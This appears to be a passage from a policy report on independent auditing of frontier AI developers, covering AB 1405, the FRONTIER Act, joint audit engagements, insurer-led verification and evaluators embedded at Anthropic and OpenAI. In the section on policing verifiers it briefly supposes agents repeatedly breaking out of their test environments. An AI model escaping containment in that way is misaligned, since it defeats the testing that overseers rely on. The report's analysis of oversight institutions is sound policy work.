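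BSA is right that AI auditing is immature, but its conclusion does not follow for AB 1405, which doesn't require anyone to buy an audit and requires auditors to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Self-review, conflicts of interest and lost records are as harmful in a young field as in an old one, and rules against them don't depend on knowing how to measure a model's hacking ability. Impact assessments are useful, but they aren't independent, because the company writes them itself.

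The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups argued that auditors should be professionals who face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct or negligence, owe a duty of confidentiality, and work to standards that courts could rely on. Injured third parties would want something similar, although the groups' own members would be the ones audited.

The enacted law meets those demands only in part. It has rules on independence and competence, and an auditor that breaks them can lose its registration, but it does not mention negligence. The 2025 draft prohibited auditors from disclosing a client's confidential information except in listed circumstances, and from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. The enacted law omits both rules. Contracts can replace the confidentiality rule, but they are a poor replacement for the rule against misrepresentation,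 because a developer has no reason to sue over a report that misrepresents it favorably.

The Chamber also objected to the commission in the earlier version of SB 813, arguing that seven people could not master standards for industries from health care to transport. Legislators dropped the commission. The agency must now consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it must draw on existing standards where it can. This addresses the objection about expertise but gives AI companies' engineers a say in who may verify their employers.

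The California Board of Accountancy objected to the 2025 version of AB 1405, warning of inconsistency in who performs audits and how, large differences in reports and costs, and two regulators overseeing the same people (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, *AB 1405*, 2025). CalCPA, the accountants' professional society, has argued that the profession's licensing, ethics and quality rules are well suited to new subjects such as AI (CalCPA, 2026).

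The August 2026 amendments dealt with the overlap by letting accountants follow their own rules and leaving the board to investigate accountants. The inconsistency remains, as the reselling deal and the former engineer show, and the amendments arguably wrote it into law. CalMatters lists the board among the opponents, but the Senate's list from late August does not, so it is unclear whether the board still objected to the final text.

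Some of this inconsistency may be worth accepting. A single set of rules written by accountants would probably exclude the people who know how to test models, while a set written for evaluators would discard accountants' century of experience with conflicts of interest. But customers who compare two reports on the same developer will need to know which rules each auditor followed. The agency could use its rulemaking power under the law to require every auditor to name them on the first page of its report.

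## Proposals to join accountability with technical skill

An AI auditor in Illinois will have to run a compliance examination and understand frontier models, and few organizations can do both. Accounting firms answer to regulators and courts for what they sign, but most lack the skill to test a model. Evaluators such as METR have that skill but answer to hardly anyone. Researchers and legislators have suggested having evaluators work under a firm that signs the report, having a public body license and inspect assessors, or having insurers do the assessments with their own money at risk. AI companies have made voluntary promises that include small parts of each idea.

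### One firm signs, another tests

In a joint engagement, a lead auditor takes on the job, hires specialist evaluators to test the model, and signs the conclusion. Accountants already work this way when they bring in actuaries to check pension liabilities or geologists to check oil reserves.

The PCAOB's standard on outside specialists, AS 1210, requires the auditor to assess the specialist's knowledge and skill, look into any ties to the client, and evaluate the data, assumptions and methods behind the result. Under international standards, including ISAE 3000, hiring an expert does not reduce the firm's responsibility for its conclusion, and a report that mentions the expert must not imply otherwise.

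An American lead auditor can divide responsibility with another accounting firm that audited a subsidiary. The lead auditor discloses the division and the subsidiary's size in its report, and each firm then answers for its own part. METR is not an accounting firm, so a lead auditor that hired it could not use this rule.

The lead auditor does not guarantee all of the specialist's work. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot break into a company's network. A firm examines the claim for a named customer, hires a specialist evaluator to run the tests, and signs a clean opinion. The claim is false, and the customer loses $10 million. Both the firm and the evaluator knew who would rely on the work and why, so under the Restatement rule both probably owed the customer a duty of care.

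| What went wrong | Who was careless | Whom the customer can probably sue |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator counted refusals as failed attempts, and nobody at the firm opened the logs | Both | Either, or both |
| The evaluator falsified the logs, and the firm checked them with reasonable care | The evaluator | The evaluator |
| The tests were sound, but the firm's opinion claimed more than they showed | The firm | The firm |

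The middle row leaves a gap if the evaluator cannot pay damages. A legislature could close it by making the lead auditor liable for the evaluator's mistakes even when the lead was careful. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, has a similar clause that would let a licensed verifier subcontract specialist work "while remaining fully responsible" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

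The contract between the firm and the evaluator determines who ultimately bears the loss. If it caps the evaluator's liability at the $500,000 fee, the firm could pay the customer $10 million and recover only $500,000, which gives the firm a strong reason to inspect the logs.

The AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that insures AI agents, already offer a product along these lines. It combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security, with certification against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. According to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the certification involves technical tests of the agents, repeated every quarter. Desai's company sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in the market's growth, but she warns that better methods cannot guarantee credible results. Nobody has yet published evidence that the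 combination finds more problems than either part would alone.

For *Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values* (2020), Emily Griffith interviewed auditors and the valuation specialists who work with them. She found that auditors tended to make the specialists' work fit their existing view of the client. The same could happen in an AI audit. If an evaluator wrote that the model failed in 50 attempts but that a better-equipped team could well succeed, the lead auditor might report the failures and leave out the caveat.

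The best objection to joint engagements is that the person who signs cannot judge the work. In the earlier example, the chance that a claim was false despite a clean report was 4.8% if a candid assessor found 80% of problems, and 14.9% if it found 30%. If the lead auditor cannot tell these two kinds of evaluator apart and hires one at random, the chance is 10.1% across its clean opinions, which all look equally reliable because they carry the same signature.

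But a lead auditor that can't run the tests can still check the logs for refusals and scoring errors. It can't easily judge whether the evaluator tried hard enough to bring out the model's full ability, so it is worth paying a second evaluator to criticize the first one's work. Griffith's finding suggests also attaching the evaluator's own unedited findings to the signed opinion, so that readers could see whether the firm had dropped a caveat.

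### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a public body to oversee AI auditors as the PCAOB oversees the auditors of listed companies. The PCAOB inspects the largest accounting firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors pick audits, mostly ones that look risky, then read the files and question the audit team. The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

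Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with others whose auditors it could not, because some governments refused to let its inspectors in. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. All these companies had to follow American listing rules, so the comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of inspection than a simple before-and-after study would.

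*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits or losses after the inspection regime began to cover a company's auditor, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. However, *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found little sign that companies used the inspection reports when they chose an auditor. The regime therefore appears to work mainly by changing what auditors do, and less by helping companies choose better ones.

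In 2024 the PCAOB found that 39% of the audits it reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the firm's opinion, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms the rate fell from 26% to 20%. These figures overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors look for risky ones, and insufficient evidence does not mean that the accounts were wrong. But a 20% failure rate at the best-funded firms, two decades after inspections began, is a discouraging sign for AI auditors, who have yet to agree on their methods.

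The inspector also needs protection from the firms it inspects. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to examine. Some of the information came from a former PCAOB employee whom KPMG had hired, and some from people still working at the PCAOB. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An inspector of AI assessors would face this danger from the start, because it would recruit from a few hundred specialists who mostly know each other.

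### Regulatory markets and the FRONTIER Act

The PCAOB mainly checks whether auditors followed written standards. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, proposes relying less on written procedure. In her "regulatory markets", as Weil summarizes them, governments would license private regulators and hold them accountable for safety standards, and AI developers would have to pay for oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete to find better methods. Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned a related version into model legislation built around IVOs, the verification bodies that California will designate under its own scheme.

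Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a compulsory federal version on 23 July 2026. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license and oversee IVOs. Its duties depend on a developer's size over the previous three years:

- A large frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would need an outside audit every year of whether it followed its own safety framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other.
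- A very large one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to retain an IVO, which would assess whether its safeguards were good enough and could see unredacted records at any time.

An IVO that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend its development or use. The bill would also ban material misrepresentations in IVOs' reports, a ban that California's legislators dropped from AB 1405. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Comptroller General would report to Congress every year on whether IVOs remained independent of the AI industry.

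Independence from the whole industry is a broader test than accountants face, since they need only be independent of the client. It is unclear from the licensing clauses how an IVO that earns its fees from AI developers could pass it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would leave the details to regulations on conflicts of interest, funding sources and staff, due within 180 days of enactment. Depending on how officials wrote those regulations, Apollo could be disqualified from verifying anyone because it sells monitoring tools, and PwC because it resells ChatGPT.

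The standard an IVO would apply is even less settled. The IVO would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose it expects $20 billion of benefits from a model that might cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 0.1%, the expected harm is $1 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected harm is $30 billion and the model fails. No evaluator can measure that chance well enough to distinguish the two cases with confidence, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite answers, and a court would struggle to find either negligent.

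An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had spotted the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This defence is sensible because an auditor should not be punished for a client's refusal. But it also gives an IVO a reason to list every conceivable weakness, and a developer may miss the important ones in a long list.

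It is unclear whether the bill would protect IVOs from lawsuits. A draft released in June would have given them a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Trahan's summary of the July bill doesn't mention a shield, but it may have left it out. With a shield, an IVO could still lose its licence for mistakes, but it would owe nothing to the people they injured.

OpenAI supports mandatory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, and it had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Trahan is rewriting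 the bill. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. One change would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors.

The July bill would also have stopped states from imposing new requirements that developers undergo outside audits, and Trahan's summary named the Illinois law among its targets. The revision she outlined on 19 November would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and President Trump would still have to sign it or Congress would have to override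 his veto.

### Whether a state can police the verifiers

Weil's main objection to licensing is that a government able to second-guess verifiers would hardly need them. Supporters answer that the state can judge verifiers by results. Fathom (2026) praises the bill for letting officials revoke a licence "when a verifier's work does not hold up in the field". This would work well for frequent failures. If agents that one IVO had approved kept breaking out of their test environments, officials could see the pattern without a theory of how models deceive.

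Revoking an IVO's licence after harm occurs works badly for disasters. If each of five developers has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the first would come after 200 years on average. A lenient IVO would keep its licence until then, and revocation would come too late to prevent the disaster. The bill tries to avoid this by also allowing revocation for inadequate safeguards. But officials would then have to judge the safeguards before anything has gone wrong, which takes expertise that Weil doubts the government can find.

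The more convincing reply is that checking a sample takes fewer experts than doing all the work. Suppose an IVO makes ten assessments a year and softens two of them. If inspectors repeat two of the ten, chosen at random, and can recognize a softened report when they repeat the tests, they have a 38% chance of catching at least one in a year and 76% over three years. The inspectors would need enough skilled staff to repeat a fifth of the IVO's work. The PCAOB's record supports this reasoning, since the board reviews only a small part of the audits it oversees and still seems to have improved them.

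Weil's objection still has some force because there are so few frontier developers. The PCAOB can spread its inspectors over thousands of audits, but perhaps five companies would need an IVO. Inspectors who repeated one of the five assessments would learn little about the other four, and repeating all five would amount to doing the verifiers' job. The government does have some of the necessary expertise, since CAISI already has people who can test frontier models. A licensing body would be most useful for the more numerous developers that need only the annual compliance audit.

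### Insurers as verifiers

Weil would give the verifier's job to insurers, who lose money if they get it wrong. Congress would require each frontier developer to buy liability insurance. Before setting a price, the insurer would assess the developer's models and safety practices, using its own specialists or hiring an outside evaluator. It would monitor the developer during the policy and could make renewal depend on fixing a fault. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), would trigger a new assessment. Officials would set the minimum coverage and check that the insurer could pay, but would not need to judge any model.

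His example is car insurance. American insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which tests and rates cars, and they want the ratings to be accurate because they pay for crashes. Insurance for AI already exists on a smaller scale. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and some underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbot errors. AIUC requires a company to pass an audit against AIUC-1 to get a policy. These policies cover ordinary commercial losses, not catastrophes.

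Insurers do not always watch their customers closely. For *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), the law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people throughout the market for insurance that protects company directors from shareholder lawsuits. They found that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered or to make them behave better. The parallel with auditing is close, because these insurers were paying for some of the same frauds that auditors had missed. An insurer can profit by charging risky customers more, which is often cheaper than making them safer.

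An insurer also pays only what the developer legally owes. If the hospital patient in the earlier example cannot prove that the developer was liable for the criminal's attack, the insurer owes her nothing and has no reason to worry about such attacks. Crowell & Moring reports that several members of Congress have proposed bills that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Such laws would help Weil's plan more than any rule about insurance alone.

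Relying parties might also learn less from an insurer than from METR. An insurer that found a flaw would want the developer to fix it, but it would also have to defend the developer in court, where its report could become the claimant's best evidence. It would therefore prefer to warn the developer privately. Weil wants the law to make insurers disclose their risk assessments and to hold them responsible for false ones. Without the duty to disclose, his system would produce very few public reports.

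### A $1 billion policy and a $100 billion loss

The plan works least well for the largest risks, as Weil acknowledges. Suppose an insurer sells a developer a policy that pays up to $1 billion a year. For an extra $1 million, the insurer can make a more careful assessment that halves the chance of each of three harms. The last two columns show how much the more careful assessment would save on average each year.

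| Harm | Total loss | Yearly chance without and with extra care | Saving to everyone | Saving to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leak customers' data | $200 million | 2%, 1% | $2 million | $2 million |
| A cyberattack closes many hospitals | $5 billion | 0.5%, 0.25% | $12.5 million | $2.5 million |
| A model helps to cause an epidemic | $100 billion | 0.1%, 0.05% | $50 million | $0.5 million |

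For the data leak, the insurer's interest matches the public's. For the epidemic, the insurer gets one hundredth of the benefit of extra care, because it pays at most $1 billion however many people fall ill. The public would gain 50 times what the extra care cost, but an insurer that considered only this harm would save half of what it spent.

Raising the limit helps only up to a point. A $2 billion limit would make the extra $1 million just worth spending, but if the test for biological risks cost $10 million, the limit would have to be $20 billion. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than private insurers could pay.

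His reply is that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses largely prevent disasters too. He points to the attack on Hugging Face, in which weak containment caused a limited loss but could also have contributed to a much worse one. The table shows when this reply works. If a $1 million programme to improve containment halved all three risks, the insurer would save $5 million and so would pay for it, and the public would also be better protected against the epidemic. If the $1 million instead paid for a test of whether the model could help to design a virus, it would affect only the risk in the last row, and the insurer would not pay for it. The tests that matter most for extreme risks are often like this one.

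Weil also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes. American nuclear operators already do this, which adds roughly $16 billion to each plant's own insurance. If each of five AI developers owed up to $5 billion for a rival's disaster, halving a 0.1% annual chance of that disaster would be worth $2.5 million a year to each of the other four. They would want to know how careful the rival was, but no company would let competitors examine its unreleased models. The nuclear industry dealt with this problem by setting up a common inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and AI developers would need something similar.

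For the rest of the extreme risks, he relies on disclosure, liability for false assessments and targeted public oversight. The liability has the same flaw as the policy, because an insurer that ran out of money paying for the catastrophe could not pay for its false assessment either. A regulator could penalize a false assessment before any harm occurred, but only if it had the expertise to recognize one. Insurance therefore removes the need for expert officials only for the harms that insurers can afford to cover.

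### Evaluators with desks at the companies

Without waiting for legislation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Amodei said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

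Anthropic's choice of Faculty, an AI specialist owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator raised doubts about independence. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture had formed a joint business group in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The SEC would not let an accounting firm audit a listed company with which it ran a material joint business, and California's registration rule would probably cause trouble for Accenture too if the work counted as a covered audit.

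The terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October for METR are much stronger. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes them:

- Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk staff. They cannot see customers' data, communications with lawyers or, in most cases, the design of the models.
- METR can publish its views on risk, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval.
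- Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly that it thinks the cuts excessive.
- Evaluators must own no shares in Anthropic and must not depend on it financially or operationally.
- METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

These terms improve on those of METR's earlier pilot with four companies, when a developer could withdraw without readers learning that it had ever taken part. They also come closer to the separation that accountants expect between people who judge a client and people who collaborate with it. But Anthropic gives only some evaluators this freedom. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the company sorts evaluators into three tiers by their access and whether they need its approval to publish. Anthropic told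 Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve the reports of firms that are new to it, while they learn how its models work. This rule puts the tightest control on new evaluators, which have the least reputation to protect them against pressure.

OpenAI told Reuters that it does not seek approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Its pilot with Apollo Research began later. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still finalizing contracts with assessors in October. OpenAI had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policy on sensitive information. Two of them believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, embedded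 evaluators learn much of what they know by talking with staff, who will say less if they fear for their jobs.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank can't remove its examiners. Anthropic's promises are considerably stricter than AEF-1's disclosure rules, but Anthropic could end the arrangement without having to tell any regulator why. Illinois's audit duty will not change this, since an annual compliance audit does not require anyone to keep evaluators on site.

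### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists the four layers of oversight the companies promised: technical controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess them, and an independent board committee that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

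The board committee resembles a listed company's audit committee, but the published descriptions do not say that it hires the auditor or sets the auditor's pay. The accord does not specify who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai points out that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. A company could hire the firm that helped to design its controls. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to write standards, so they will draft the rules for their own assessors unless somebody else does it first.

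The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also treats two kinds of work as interchangeable. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test in its safety framework without assessing whether the tests were any good. An evaluator could show that a safeguard fails without checking whether the developer used it consistently. The accord would accept either kind of work alone, whereas a joint engagement would supply both. Even a joint engagement would leave some uncertainty. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results show much beyond the test settings.

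The table compares what would happen under each arrangement to an assessor that hid or carelessly missed a serious problem, and where, besides the developer, an injured outsider could seek compensation.

| Arrangement | Assessor hides a problem | Assessor carelessly misses one | Who else might pay an injured outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint engagement led by an accounting firm | Fraud claims and loss of licence | Discipline, and negligence claims from people it owed a duty | The firm and its insurer, and perhaps the evaluator |
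| IVO under the July FRONTIER Act | Breach of the ban on misrepresentation | Possible loss of licence | The IVO, if ordinary negligence law allows and no shield applies |
| Insurer as verifier, on Weil's plan | Liability for a false assessment | Larger claims to pay | The insurer, up to the policy limit |
| METR at Anthropic | Damage to its reputation | Damage to its reputation | METR, if a court found a duty of care |
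| External auditor under the accord | Nothing in the accord | Nothing in the accord | The auditor, if a court found a duty of care |

The companies have published terms on access, redaction, shareholdings and funding since September, but they appear to have published nothing on liability. The public does not know whether Anthropic would cover METR's legal costs if an outsider sued, whether Faculty's contract caps its liability, or whether any embedded evaluator carries insurance. The accord does not address these points either.

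Publication terms could still affect a lawsuit. An evaluator that publishes a favourable report with the worst passage removed risks the kind of claim that the California court allowed over the misleading references. METR's right to announce that Anthropic has cut too much therefore protects METR as well as its readers, because a report that discloses a serious gap is much harder to call a half-truth. An evaluator that needs the developer's approval to publish may be unable to disclose one.
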